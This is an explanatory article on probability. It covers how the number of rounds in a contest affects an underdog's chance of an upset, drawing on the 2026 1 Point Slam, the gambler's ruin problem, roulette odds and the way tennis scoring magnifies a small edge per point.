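# How the number of decisive events in a contest affects the chance of an upset

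## Why does the better side win a long contest more often than a short one?

Many contests consist of repeated trials of the same kind, such as the points of a tennis match, the bets of an evening at a casino, or the battles of a war. If one side is slightly more likely to win each trial, then under certain conditions its chance of winning the whole contest rises with the number of trials. This result in elementary probability theory dates back at least to the eighteenth century. It implies that a weaker competitor has a better chance in a shorter contest.

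The 1 Point Slam, a knockout tennis tournament in which every match was a single point, is an extreme case. The organisers of the Australian Open staged it on 14 January 2026, a few days before the Open began in Melbourne. Jordan Smith, a 29-year-old coach from Sydney who entered as an amateur, won the tournament and its A$1 million prize. On the way he beat Jannik Sinner, the reigning Australian Open champion, who was then ranked second in the world. According to Briscomb, in *Aussie amateur beats AO champ for $1M. payday in 1 Point Slam*, Sinner hit his only serve into the net, so Smith won the match without hitting a ball.

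The field had 48 players (Australian Open, *Draw revealed for AO 1 Point Slam Driven by Kia*). SuperSport (2026) reports that 24 were professionals and 24 were amateurs and celebrity guests, and that the 16 top seeds skipped the first round. A seed therefore had to win five points to take the title, and everyone else had to win six. Smith's six opponents, listed in Tennis Majors' *Jordan Smith stuns the stars to claim one point Slam glory* (2026), were a footballer, then Laura Pigossi, Sinner, Amanda Anisimova, Pedro Martínez and, in the final, Joanna Garland, the women's world number 117. *The million-dollar man* (A'Hearn, 2026) incorrectly states that he had to beat 48 players.

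The rules favoured the amateurs on each point. Rock, paper, scissors decided who could choose whether to serve, and a professional who served got one attempt, while an amateur got the usual two. The organisers' documents give different definitions of a professional. Tennis Australia's *AO26 1 Point Slam* regulations, written for the local qualifying events, limit only players with a current world ranking to one serve. Tennis Australia's page of answers for entrants extends the limit to anyone who had ever held a ranking. Smith had held one, but the organisers evidently applied the narrower rule in Melbourne, because he got two serves there. According to the point-by-point account in Robicia Tennis' *Jordan Smith stuns the tennis world as he takes the million dollars*, his first serve in the semi-final went long and he won the point with his second.

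Smith had been ranked 1,141st in the world, in April 2023 according to Robicia Tennis. A'Hearn reports that he had also won two national junior titles in singles and three in doubles. Hypolite (2026) reports in *One Point Slam Shock* that many fans objected to the word "amateur" because Smith had played about a dozen professional tournaments between 2020 and 2023. The objection seems fair, because Smith was far better than the ordinary club player the publicity suggested, though he would have had almost no chance against Sinner over five sets.

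### One outsider or any outsider

Smith's victory was less improbable than his winning streak might suggest. He won 17 single points in a row: five at a local event, six to become champion of New South Wales and six in Melbourne. *Three more things we learned about the 1 Point Slam* gives the chance of a fair coin landing the right way 17 times in a row as 1 in 131,072, but expresses doubt that the points were really even. That figure is the chance for one person named in advance. According to the Australian Open's *1 Point Slam* announcement, more than 5,000 people entered the local events, and the format guaranteed that somebody would come out of each state's draw unbeaten. The surprising part of Smith's run is the six points in Melbourne, especially the last five, which he played against professionals.

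An invented but plausible example shows how much the distinction matters. Suppose a strong amateur has an 80% chance against the amateur or celebrity he meets first and a 40% chance against each of the five professionals he meets afterwards. His chance of winning the title is 0.8 × 0.4⁵, or about 0.8%. Only one player can win, so the players' chances add. If ten of the 24 outsiders were this good, the chance that one of the ten would win would be about 8%. Such a win would still be unlikely, but its chance would be far higher than one in 131,072.

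The results of the night do not allow a much better estimate. According to Robicia Tennis's list of every point, outsiders won 7 of the 17 points they played against current professionals, excluding one doubles specialist whom the umpires allowed only one serve. Smith won all five of his points, while the other outsiders, several of them celebrities who could barely play, won 2 of 12. Smith's record is not a good measure of his skill either, because he would have attracted no attention if he had lost a point.

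Even so, such upsets are much rarer in ordinary tennis. Sky Sports' *Australian Open Million Dollar One Point Slam* (2026) notes that since 2024 only two other men had won an event that both Sinner and Carlos Alcaraz, the world number one, had entered. They were Andrey Rublev, a leading professional, in Madrid in 2024, and Smith at the One Point Slam.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the shortness of the matches, because the format changed other things too. Of the 47 points that Robicia Tennis classifies, five ended when a player with only one serve missed it, and normal rules would have allowed a second serve. Pressure also seems to have mattered. Smith noticed that the professionals preferred to receive, so when he won the game of rock, paper, scissors he made Sinner serve. He told A'Hearn the next day that Sinner had "psyched himself out a little bit", though this is the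 winner's own explanation and should carry limited weight. The next edition, in January 2027, will not make it possible to separate these influences either, since TNT Sports' *One Point Slam to return at 2027 Australian Open* (2026) reports that the one-serve rule will stay.

### The arithmetic of a majority

We can use mathematics to isolate the effect of a contest's length by holding everything else fixed. A *round* is one event whose result counts towards the outcome of a contest: a bet, a point, a goal, a battle. A match in the 1 Point Slam had one round. The *favourite* is the side more likely to win a single round, the *underdog* is the other side, and an *upset* is a contest that the underdog wins. The favourite's *edge* is the amount by which its chance of winning a round exceeds one half, so a side with a 55% chance has an edge of 5 percentage points, or 0.05. Before the 1 Point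 Slam final, Garland put her chances at "50-50" (Kallet, 2026, *Garland steals the show at Australian Open's 1 Point Slam*). If she was right, the edge was zero and the match had no underdog.

Rounds are *independent* when the result of one does not change the chances in another, as with coin tosses. Points in a tennis match are not quite independent, because players tire and get discouraged, but independence is the natural assumption to start with.

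In some contests, such as baseball's World Series, the first team to win four games takes the title. Cook (2018) calculates the favourite's chance of winning such a series by adding its chances of winning in four, five, six and seven games. If the favourite wins each game with probability p and the underdog with probability q = 1 − p, the favourite wins in four straight games with probability p⁴. To win in exactly five, it must lose one of the first four and then win the fifth, which can happen in four ways, so the probability is 4p⁴q. The same reasoning gives 10p⁴q² for six games and 20p⁴q³ for seven. At p = 0.55, the four probabilities are roughly 9.2%, 16.5%, 18.5% and 16.7%, which gives the favourite a 60.8% chance of winning the series.

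Nothing would change if the teams always played all seven games, because a team that already has four wins cannot lose its majority. This allows a single formula for any contest under the *majority rule*, where the side that wins more rounds wins the contest. For an odd number of rounds n, the favourite's chance is the sum

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ qⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 up to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing which k of the n rounds the favourite wins. Each term is the probability of exactly k wins, and the sum runs over every k that makes a majority.

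A short argument shows why P must rise with n. Suppose the two sides have played n rounds and then agree to play two more. The extra rounds can change the winner only if the lead is exactly one. Either the favourite is one behind and wins both, or it is one ahead and loses both. If n = 2m + 1, the first case has probability C(n, m) pᵐ⁺² qᵐ⁺¹ and the second has probability C(n, m) pᵐ⁺¹ qᵐ⁺². The first is p/q times the second, so whenever p is greater than q, every extra pair of rounds helps the favourite. At p = 0.55, going from one round to three adds pq(p − q), or about 2.5 percentage points, to the favourite's chance of winning.

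### Lead and scatter

We can better see how fast the favourite's chance rises by following its lead, which is the number of rounds it has won minus the number it has lost. Each win adds 1 to the lead and each loss subtracts 1. If the favourite has an edge a, so that it wins each round with probability ½ + a, the lead changes by an average of (½ + a) − (½ − a) = 2a per round. These averages add, so the expected lead after n rounds is 2an.

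Luck scatters the actual lead around this figure. Statisticians measure scatter by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which for one round comes to 1 − 4a². The variances of independent rounds also add, giving n(1 − 4a²) for the whole contest. But variance is in squared units. The typical distance between the actual lead and the expected one is its square root, the standard deviation:

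√n × √(1 − 4a²),

which is barely less than √n when the edge is small. The expected lead therefore grows in proportion to n and the scatter only in proportion to √n. With four times as many rounds, the favourite's expected lead is four times as large and the scatter only twice as large.

Luck has a larger absolute effect in a long contest than in a short one. After a thousand rounds, the lead is commonly about 30 rounds above or below its average, which is impossible in a contest of seven. But good and bad luck partly cancel, while the edge favors the same side in every round and eventually outweighs the luck that remains.

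Dividing the expected lead by the standard deviation tells us how unusual a run of luck the underdog needs. For all but quite short contests the possible leads follow a bell curve closely, and this gives the normal approximation

P ≈ Φ(2a√n / √(1 − 4a²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. The approximation is good even for small n. For seven rounds at 55% it yields 60.5%, against the exact 60.8%.

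| Rounds | Expected lead at 55% per round | Standard deviation of the lead | Favourite wins, at 51% per round | Favourite wins, at 55% per round | Favourite wins, at 60% per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 52% | 61% | 71% |
| 21 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 54% | 68% | 83% |
| 101 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 100.1 | 31.5 | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.99% |

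If the better side has a 55% chance of winning each round, its expected lead equals the standard deviation of the lead at about 100 rounds. In shorter contests, ordinary luck is enough for an upset. At 1,001 rounds, the underdog has to do more than three standard deviations better than expected to win, which happens less than once in a thousand contests.

The approximation also gives the number of rounds needed for a chosen level of certainty. In a bell curve, 95% of the area lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the favourite reaches a 95% chance of winning when n is about 1.645² / 4a², or roughly 0.68 / a². That is about 270 rounds if the favourite has a 55% chance of winning each round, and about 6,800 if it has a 51% chance. Because the edge is squared, an edge one fifth the size requires 25 times as many rounds.

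In 1952 the statistician Frederick Mosteller examined whether a seven-game World Series is long enough to identify the better team. If the better team wins 55% of games, a seven-game series is too short to identify it reliably, since the weaker team takes the title about four times in ten. *Conditional probability and the length of a championship series* takes up Mosteller's study and argues that the assumption of a constant chance in every game fits the history of baseball, basketball and hockey championships poorly, and that a constant 50% fits especially badly. The formula is best seen as a baseline from which real contests depart, sometimes by a lot.

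In *The One-Point Slam*, an article on the tournament, the mathematician Yates states the rule slightly differently, saying that between closely matched players, the better player's advantage over a whole match grows as the square root of the number of points needed to win it. The 51% column is consistent with this. A contest of 101 rounds is about 14 times as long as one of seven, and the favourite's margin above a 50% chance grows from 2.2 to 8.0 percentage points, a factor of 3.7, close to the square root of 14. With a larger edge, the growth slows sooner because the chance of winning cannot exceed 100%.

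Yates also describes how table tennis changed its scoring with little effect on the better player's chance of winning. Until 2001 a match went to the first player to win two games of 21 points. Officials wanted closer games, so they cut the game to 11 points and raised the number of games needed to four. Yates's rule of thumb is to multiply the points per game by the games needed, which gives 42 for the old format and 44 for the new. An exact calculation, ignoring the requirement to win a game by two clear points, shows that a player who wins 51% of points would win 57.7% of matches under the old format and 58.0% under the new one. Tennis similarly groups points into games and games into sets.

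### Condorcet's jury theorem

The same mathematics appeared in political theory long before anyone applied it to sport. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, considered a group choosing by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. He assumed that each voter is more likely than not to be right and that voters err independently of one another, premises that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes as simple forms of competence and independence. Under these premises a larger group is more likely to reach the correct answer, and its chance approaches certainty as it grows. If three jurors are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

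The jury theorem applies to contests if rounds replace voters and the favourite replaces the correct answer. When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger jury is less likely to reach the correct answer, so the best jury has one member. Similarly, an underdog is more likely to lose each round than to win it, so its chance of winning the contest is highest when there is only one round.

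Critics of the jury theorem have mostly attacked its premises, and their criticisms also apply to contests. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the premises of independence and competence are in tension. They reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible because it rests on unjustified premises, but they accept that larger groups are more reliable. If a jury hears a persuasive but lying witness, the jurors will tend to err together, and a thousand of them are then hardly more reliable than twelve. Likewise, a general whose maps are wrong may lose ten battles for that one reason, and those battles are much weaker evidence of which army is better than ten independent battles would be.

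### Three rules for deciding a contest

So far we have assumed the majority rule, under which a side can lose many rounds and still win. For example, a team can lose three games in a best-of-seven series and still be champion. Many contests use other rules, and their length can affect the chance of an upset quite differently.

Under the *all-rounds rule*, a side wins the contest only if it wins every round. A knockout tournament works this way for each entrant. Smith, for example, had to win all six of his matches in Melbourne. Each extra round is another chance to lose, so a side that must win every round is less likely to win a longer contest, even if it is the favourite in each round.

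Under the *one-success rule*, a side wins the contest if it wins any single round. For example, a burglar trying the doors along a corridor needs to find only one unlocked. A longer contest helps the side that needs one success, even if that side is the underdog in every round. Its opponent must win every round, as the caretaker must lock every door, so the one-success rule and the rule that a side must win every round describe the same contest from opposite sides.

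Only the majority rule, then, favours whichever side is better. Whether the other two rules help or hurt a side depends on the task it has to perform, not on its skill.

The three rules give the same result over a single round and differ only over several rounds. The 1 Point Slam could be made longer in two ways, which would have opposite effects on its strongest player's chance of winning. Suppose Sinner wins 70% of single points against anyone he meets. As a seed he needs to win five in a row, so his chance of the title is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the organisers made every match the best of seven points, he would win 87% of matches and his chance of the title would rise to about 51%. If they instead kept the single-point matches and enlarged the field so that he had to win seven in a row, his chance would fall to about 8%.

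## Why do gamblers go broke, and when does a large reserve beat a better player?

Some contests have no fixed number of rounds and end only when one side runs out of coins, chips or points. Mathematicians study them through a problem called the *gambler's ruin*, in which two players each start with a pile of these units and the loser of each round gives one to the winner.

A side's *stake* is how many more rounds it must lose than win to be eliminated. In the gambler's ruin, this is the number of units it starts with. A lone player who stops at a target is in effect facing an opponent who also has a stake. If someone brings 50 dollars to a casino, bets one dollar at a time and plans to leave with 100, the casino's stake is in effect 50, because the player stops once it has lost 50 dollars.

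### Pascal's question

Blaise Pascal posed an early version of the problem to Pierre de Fermat, using three dice. One player scores a point when the dice add up to 11, the other when they add up to 14, and other totals do not count. If the opponent has any points, the scorer cancels one of them instead of adding a point, so the first player to lead by 12 wins. Pierre de Carcavi, a friend of Fermat's, described the exchange to the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens in a letter of 28 September 1656, translated in *Correspondence of Huygens Regarding Games of Chance* (2009). Pascal thought the question was so hard that he doubted Fermat could answer it. Fermat replied at once that the player with 11 could offer odds of 1,156 to 1 on winning, but not 1,157 to 1.

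Three dice make 11 in 27 ways and 14 in 15 ways, so the favourite wins about 64% of the rounds that count. Two weeks after Carcavi's letter, Huygens sent back a general rule for players with equal stakes. He reduced the ratio from 27:15 to 9:5, then raised each number to the power of the points needed to win. For 12 points, the odds are 9¹² to 5¹², or about 1,156.8 to 1. In 1657 he printed the problem as the last exercise in his treatise *De Ratiociniis in Ludo Aleae*, where the players start with 12 tokens each and pass them back and forth.

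### The chance of winning

Suppose a player wins each round with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p. There are T units in total, and the player holds n of them. Let w(n) be the player's chance of ending up with all T. A player with nothing has lost, so w(0) = 0, and a player with everything has won, so w(T) = 1.

After the next round the player holds either n + 1 units or n − 1, and the contest carries on from there as if it had just begun. So

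w(n) = p × w(n + 1) + q × w(n − 1).

Since p and q add up to 1, we can write the left side as p × w(n) + q × w(n) and rearrange:

w(n + 1) − w(n) = r × [w(n) − w(n − 1)], where r = q/p.

The difference on the left is what one more unit is worth, meaning how much it adds to the chance of winning. Each unit is worth r times as much as the one before. If the first is worth w(1), the second is worth r × w(1), the third r² × w(1), and n units together are worth

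w(n) = w(1) × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹).

All T units together must be worth exactly 1, and this fixes w(1). In a fair game r is 1, every unit is worth the same, and w(n) = n/T. In an unfair game the geometric series adds up to

w(n) = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − rᵀ).

With equal stakes, T is 2n and the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + rⁿ). The odds are then pⁿ to qⁿ, which is Huygens's rule. *Solution to Huygen's Fifth Exercise* (Pulskamp, 2009) solves Pascal's dice problem from the same recurrence and gets the same odds.

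An older proof assigns the chips different values. The player's bottom chip is worth r, the next r², and so on up to rⁿ at the top of the pile. The sequence continues with rⁿ⁺¹ for the opponent's top chip and runs down to the bottom of that pile. The players always bet their top chips, so the player risks one chip to win another worth r times as much, which exactly offsets the difference between p and q. Every round is therefore fair in these values, and so is the whole contest. This means that the player's chance of winning times the value of the opponent's pile equals the player's chance of losing times the value of the player's own pile. Solving for the chance of winning gives the formula above.

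Lehman, Leighton and Meyer's *Gambler's Ruin* attributes this idea to Pascal. LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin*, taken from a different textbook, attributes it to Abraham de Moivre, who published it in 1711. De Moivre seems the safer choice because, although Carcavi reported that Pascal and Fermat each had a proof, neither published his method.

The expected length of the contest follows from the average gain. The player gains p − q units per round on average, and its expected gain over the whole contest is T × w(n) − n. Dividing the second by the first gives

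expected number of rounds = [T × w(n) − n] / (p − q).

In a fair game both quantities are zero, and a separate calculation gives the average number of rounds as n(T − n), the product of the two stakes. Two players with 10 units each play 100 rounds on average before one goes broke. With stakes of 500 and 100 units, the average is 50,000.

### The house edge

An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, of which 18 are red, 18 black and two green zeros. A bet on red pays as if the chance of winning were one half, but the chance is 18/38, or 47.4%. The casino thus wins 52.6% of rounds, an edge of 2.6 percentage points over an even chance. Gamblers usually use the *house edge*, the average share of each bet that the player loses. It is twice as large, because a player who wins 18 bets in 38 and loses 20 is down two units out of 38, or 5.26%. *The science of the casino* (Haghani, 2025) gives a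 house edge of 2.7% for the European wheel, which has a single zero.

Even this small disadvantage makes success very unlikely over many bets. If a player bets single dollars on red and tries to turn 50 dollars into 100, r is 10/9 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (10/9)⁵⁰), or about 0.5%. Norton (2022), in *The Gambler's Ruin*, calculates that the attempt lasts about 940 bets on average. At a loss of roughly five cents a bet, that adds up to nearly all of the player's 50 dollars. In a fair game, the attempt would take 2,500 bets on average and succeed half the time.

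The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Revenue Report* (2026) lists a "win percent" of 17.96 for roulette in July 2026, more than three times the house edge on a single bet. The percentage is higher because casinos usually calculate it as a share of the money players exchange for chips, and players bet the same chips several times before they leave.

Bringing more money hardly helps a gambler when the odds are against him. Lehman and colleagues consider a gambler who has 500 dollars and wants to win another 100. In a fair game, he would succeed five times in six. At American roulette, betting a dollar at a time, his chance is less than 1 in 37,000, even if he starts with five billion dollars. If a player wins each one-unit bet with probability p and loses it with a higher probability q, the chance of ever getting m units ahead is below (p/q)ᵐ, however much money the player starts with.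 For the roulette player, this upper bound is (18/20)¹⁰⁰.

As in a contest of fixed length, the average loss grows faster than the spread in results due to luck, so a gambler who has no lucky run early needs an increasingly unlikely one later. Haghani gives a more hopeful example, in which a player with $25 has a better than even chance of winning $10 more. That is right for a roulette wheel with one zero, where the chance is 51%. On the two-zero wheel he uses for his other figures, the chance is 33%, and no starting sum would raise it above 35%.

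A casino's wealth, often given as a second reason why it wins, helps it outlast gamblers but earns it no profit on average if the game is fair. Haghani points out that a gambler who keeps playing against an opponent with unlimited money will eventually go broke, even at fair odds. An exercise in LibreTexts quotes a casino owner who boasted that he could take the zeros off the wheel and still make lots of money, because people would keep playing until they had lost everything. But suppose gamblers arrive with 100 dollars each and play a fair game until they have either 1,000 or nothing. On average, nine in ten go broke and the tenth leaves with a profit of 900 dollars, which is everything the other nine lost, so the casino is left with no profit to pay its staff.

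In a fair game, a larger reserve therefore makes a side win more often without making it richer on average. A casino cares only about the average, but the larger reserve is an advantage to a side whose goal is to win the contest.

### Bigger stakes make a longer contest

If both players' stakes grow equally, the contest gets longer and the better player benefits, even though neither gains an advantage in reserves. With one unit a side, the contest is a single round, so a player who wins 51% of rounds wins it 51% of the time. With 10 units a side, the same player wins 60% of the time, and the contest lasts about 99 rounds on average. With 100 units a side, the player wins 98% of the time, and the average length is about 4,800 rounds, almost fifty times as long as with 10 units.

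Under the majority rule, the same player would need about 11,000 rounds to reach a 98% chance of winning. A gambler's ruin contest needs fewer than half as many on average, because it stops as soon as one side is far enough ahead and continues while the two are close.

A stake is best measured by the number of bets it will cover. A roulette player who has 50 dollars and bets 10 at a time has a stake of 5 units and doubles his money 37% of the time. He would succeed only 0.5% of the time if he bet 1 dollar at a time, and 47% of the time if he bet all 50 at once. The house edge is 5.26% in every case, but larger bets give it fewer rounds in which to take effect.

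### A small stake against a large one

Skill can also favor one player while reserves favor the other. In the table, two players have 100 units between them, and each column shows how often a player of a given strength wins all of them.

| Units the player starts with, out of 100 | Wins 47.4% of rounds (roulette) | Wins 50% | Wins 51% | Wins 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | 1% | 4% | 33% |
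| 5 | under 0.01% | 5% | 18% | 87% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 10% | 34% | 98% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 20% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 90 | 35% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A better player who wins 60% of rounds but starts with 1 unit against 99 still loses two contests out of three. Starting with 5 units against 95, the same player wins 87% of the time, and with 10 against 90, 98%. The first few units make nearly all the difference because, at 60%, r is 2/3 and each unit adds a third less to the chance of winning than the one before. The first unit adds 33 percentage points, the second 22, the third 15, and the tenth less than one.

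The size of the opponent's reserve matters little. With a stake of 5 units, the 60% player wins 88% of the time against an opponent who also has 5, and 87% against an opponent with unlimited funds. LibreTexts shows that a favourite with n units goes broke against an infinitely rich opponent with probability rⁿ. For a small edge a, the favourite therefore has at least an even chance against any reserve once its stake reaches about 0.17/a, and at least a 95% chance at about 0.75/a. These stakes are 18 and 75 units for a player who wins 51% of rounds, and 2 and 8 units for one who wins 60%.

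So a large reserve beats a better player only if the better player's own stake is small relative to their edge. *Notes on the Gamber's Ruin Problem* (2018) gives an extreme case, in which a player who wins 26 rounds in 36 starts with 10 dollars and plays against the whole fortune of Jeff Bezos, then the richest person in the world. The player wins everything more than 99.99% of the time. At one round a second, winning the first billion would take almost 32 years if the player never lost, and about 71 years at the player's average rate of gain.

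If a skilled player with a small stake goes broke against a less skilled opponent with a large reserve, it will probably happen early. A player who wins 60% of rounds but starts with a single unit has a 40% chance of going broke in the first round and a 54% chance of going broke by the end of the fifth. The total risk is 67%, so about four fifths of it falls in the first five rounds of a contest that lasts about 160 on average. If the player reaches 10 units, the remaining risk is under 2%. With a starting stake of 5 units, the risk is spread over more rounds, but more than half of it still falls in the first 17, out of an average of about 410.

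### When a win pays more than a loss costs

In the classic problem, the gambler wins or loses one unit each round. Many real gambles, such as a bet on a single roulette number or an investment in a start-up, pay more but less often. Whelan (2025), in *The Gambler's Ruin with Asymmetric Payoffs*, a working paper from University College Dublin, calculated how such payoffs affect a gambler whose bets earn an average profit of 1%. The gambler starts with 100 units, bets one unit at a time, and stops when he has tripled his money or lost it all. The size of the payoff varies, but the average profit stays the same.

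When a win pays one unit, the gambler wins 50.5% of his bets and goes broke 13% of the time. When a win pays two units, he wins about a third of his bets and goes broke 34% of the time. When it pays 20, he wins fewer than one bet in 20 and goes broke 64% of the time, although his average profit per bet is the same in all three cases. He would go broke 67% of the time in a fair game with even payoffs, so at 20 to 1 his advantage barely reduces his risk of ruin. His expected final wealth is 2.6 times his starting wealth when a win pays one unit, 2.0 times when it pays two, and 1.1 times when it pays 20.

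Whelan traces this to variance. Rare, large wins make the gambler's fortune swing more widely, so it often hits zero before the small average profit adds up. A payoff of K to 1 multiplies the variance of each bet by about K, which has roughly the same effect on the risk of ruin as dividing the starting money and the target by K. Someone who starts with 5 units, aims for 15 and bets at even payoffs with the same 1% advantage goes broke 63% of the time, almost exactly the figure for 20 to 1. Large payoffs also shorten the contest. Whelan finds that a fair game that starts at 100 units and aims for 400 lasts an average of 30,000 bets at even payoffs and 934 at 99 to 1.

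The effect is reversed for a gambler with the odds against him. If each bet loses 1% on average, his chance of ruin is 98% at even payoffs and 71% at 20 to 1.

These comparisons make high payoffs look a little worse than they should, because a sensible gambler would bet less at those payoffs. Under the Kelly criterion, a 1956 rule for maximizing long-run growth in wealth, a gambler bets a share of his wealth equal to the average profit divided by the payoff. That share is 1% at even payoffs and 0.05% at 20 to 1, so Whelan's gambler bets 20 times too much at 20 to 1. If he cut his bets to a twentieth of a unit, his risk of ruin would fall back to about 13%, though he would need many more bets to reach his target.

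Whelan calculates that at even payoffs, the gambler would still go broke 13.5% of the time if he raised his target without limit. In his summary of the revised paper, *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk*, he warns gamblers and investors not to mistake a positive expected profit for safety.

### What the model assumes

The standard formula assumes that rounds are independent and that each side's chance of winning a round never changes. Roulette meets both conditions almost perfectly, since neither earlier spins nor the player's remaining money affects the wheel. Most other contests don't meet both conditions. An army that has lost half its soldiers will usually fight the next battle at worse odds, so a few early defeats can turn the better side into the weaker one. *Conditional Gambler's Ruin Problem with Arbitrary Winning and Losing Probabilities with Applications* (2025)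 relaxes the assumption of constant odds and gives formulas for the expected length of a contest in which the chance of winning a round depends on the player's current fortune.

The model also assumes that nobody adds to a stake during play. This seriously limits its use for political scientists who model wars as ruin problems, because a country can raise new armies or find new allies. If the better side can bring in reserves after a bad start, the early rounds are much less dangerous to it than the table suggests. If only the weaker side can, the effect is smaller, because a better player with an adequate stake can beat almost any reserve.

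Finally, the players have unlimited time and must continue until one of them is ruined or reaches a preset target. Real gamblers can stop whenever they like. About one in four roulette players who start with 50 dollars will be 12 dollars ahead at some point, and they can keep the money if they leave then.

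## How does tennis scoring magnify a small advantage?

Tennis players win points to win games, games to win sets, and sets to win the match. The better player's chance of winning rises at each level, so someone who wins 55% of points wins about 95% of best-of-five-set matches. In *Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis*, Martín, Martínez and Buldú (2026) analysed 1,437 matches played by Roger Federer, one of the most successful players in history. He won only 54.1% of the points but 81.7% of the matches.

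One player starts every point in a game by serving the ball, and the players take turns serving from game to game. A player wins a game by winning at least four points and leading by at least two. If each player has three points, the score is called *deuce*, and play continues until someone leads by two.

The first player to win six games with a lead of two wins the set, so a set can end 6–4 or 7–5. At 6–6 the players play a *tiebreak*, in which they take turns serving and the first to seven points with a lead of two wins the set. Most matches are the best of three sets, but at the four Grand Slam tournaments, the most important of the year, men play the best of five. A tiebreak in the deciding set of a Grand Slam match goes to ten points.

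### The chance of winning a game

Suppose the server wins each point with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p, and that points are independent. The server can win the game by four points to none, one or two, with probabilities p⁴, 4p⁴q and 10p⁴q² respectively. These are the same as the probabilities of winning a World Series in four, five or six games.

Otherwise the players split the first six points evenly and reach deuce. They can do this in 20 orders, so the probability of deuce is 20p³q³. From there the game is a gambler's ruin problem in which each player has a stake of two. By Huygens's rule, the server's odds of winning are p² to q², which is a probability of p² / (p² + q²).

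The server's chance of winning the whole game is

G = p⁴ + 4p⁴q + 10p⁴q² + 20p³q³ × p² / (p² + q²).

At p = 0.55 the first three terms add up to about 44%. The players reach deuce 30.3% of the time, and the server wins 59.9% of those games, which adds about 18%. The total is 62.3%.

*Probability of Winning at Tennis I. Theory and Data* (Newton and Keller, 2005) compares this formula with the results of the men's and women's singles semi-finalists at Wimbledon and the US Open in 2002. Pete Sampras, who won the US Open that year, won 73% of the points he served (573 of 781). The formula predicts that he would win 93% of his service games, and he won 95% (124 of 130). In 15 of the 16 cases, the prediction was within about four percentage points of the actual share.

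A best-of-seven series differs from a tennis game only when each side has three wins. The series then ends with one deciding round, while a tennis player must lead by two points to win. A favourite with a 55% chance of winning each round or point wins 60.8% of such series and 62.3% of tennis games. Peña, Das and Wu (2026), in *"Game, Set, Match" Double Delight Watching a Grand Slam Tennis Match*, find that a tennis game identifies the better player about as well as a best-of-nine series. Yet between equal players the game is shorter, averaging 6.75 points compared with 7.5 rounds for the series, because deuce adds points only when the players are level.

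### From games to matches

The same method works for a set, with games in place of points. Suppose for now that a player wins 55% of points whoever is serving, and so wins 62.3% of games. This player takes the set by 6–4 or better 69.0% of the time and by 7–5 another 7.0%. The set reaches a tiebreak 8.5% of the time, and the player wins about two thirds of those, which adds 5.5 percentage points. In total, the player wins 81.5% of sets.

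To win a best-of-three match, the player must win the first two sets or split them and win the third. If s is the chance of winning a set, the chance of winning the match is s² + 2s²(1 − s), or 91.0%. In a best-of-five match, it is 95.3%.

| Points won | Games won | Sets won | Best-of-three matches won | Best-of-five matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52.5% | 57.1% | 60.6% | 63.2% |
| 55% | 62.3% | 81.5% | 91.0% | 95.3% |
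| 60% | 73.6% | 96.3% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Serving is a large advantage. In the men's professional matches that Martín and colleagues studied, the server won 62.7% of points. A realistic calculation therefore needs two numbers, each player's chance of winning a point on their own serve. In an example from Peña and colleagues, one player wins 60% of points on serve and the other wins 55%. The first player wins 73.6% of their service games and the second wins 62.3%, so the first wins 66.9% of sets and 79.5% of best-of-five matches.

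That player wins 60% of points when serving and 45% when receiving, an average of 52.5%. If we ignore the serve and use 52.5% for every point, the player wins 80% of matches, almost the same as when we use the two separate percentages. The simpler calculation is less accurate when both players serve very well.

Newton and Keller also prove that serving first gives no advantage in a set or match. One way to see this is to imagine that the players always play ten games, even if one has already won the set. Each serves five, so the order doesn't affect how many games each is likely to win. A player who wins six or more has won the set. At 5–5 they play two more games and serve one each. If they are still level, the tiebreak shares the serve equally in a similar way.

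### The S-shaped curve

The graph of a player's chance of winning a game against their chance of winning a point is a stretched S, steepest in the middle and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%. It crosses the diagonal, where the two chances are equal, at 50%. The curve lies above the diagonal to the right of that point and below it to the left, so the favourite is more likely to win a game than a single point, and the underdog is less likely to.

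The slope at the centre of the curve shows how much the scoring multiplies a small edge. For a game the slope is 2.5, so a player who wins 51% of points wins 52.5% of games. The curve for a set, plotted against the chance of winning a game, is also an S, with a central slope of about 2.9. The curve for a best-of-five match, plotted against the chance of winning a set, has a central slope of about 1.9.

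In tennis, points decide games, games decide sets and sets decide the match, so the chance of winning at one level determines the chance at the next. When the players are nearly even, each level multiplies the edge from the level below, and the slopes multiply to 13.4 for a best-of-five match. An edge of one percentage point on each point becomes 2.5 percentage points in a game, 7.1 in a set and 13.2 in the match. The match figure is slightly below 13.4 because the curve has begun to flatten. A best-of-seven series has a slope of 2.2, so a best-of-seven-set match would magnify the edge only a little more than a best-of-five one.

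The flattening explains why Federer won fewer matches than the formulas predict. A player who wins 54% of points should win 86% of best-of-three matches and 91% of best-of-five matches, but Federer won about 82% overall. His 54% was an average over opponents of very different strength. Suppose a player wins 50% of points against half of his opponents and 60% against the others. He wins half of his best-of-three matches against the first group and nearly all against the second, or about 75% overall. If he won 55% of points against everyone, he would win 91%. The extra points he wins against weak opponents raise his average but add few match wins, because he was already almost certain to beat them.

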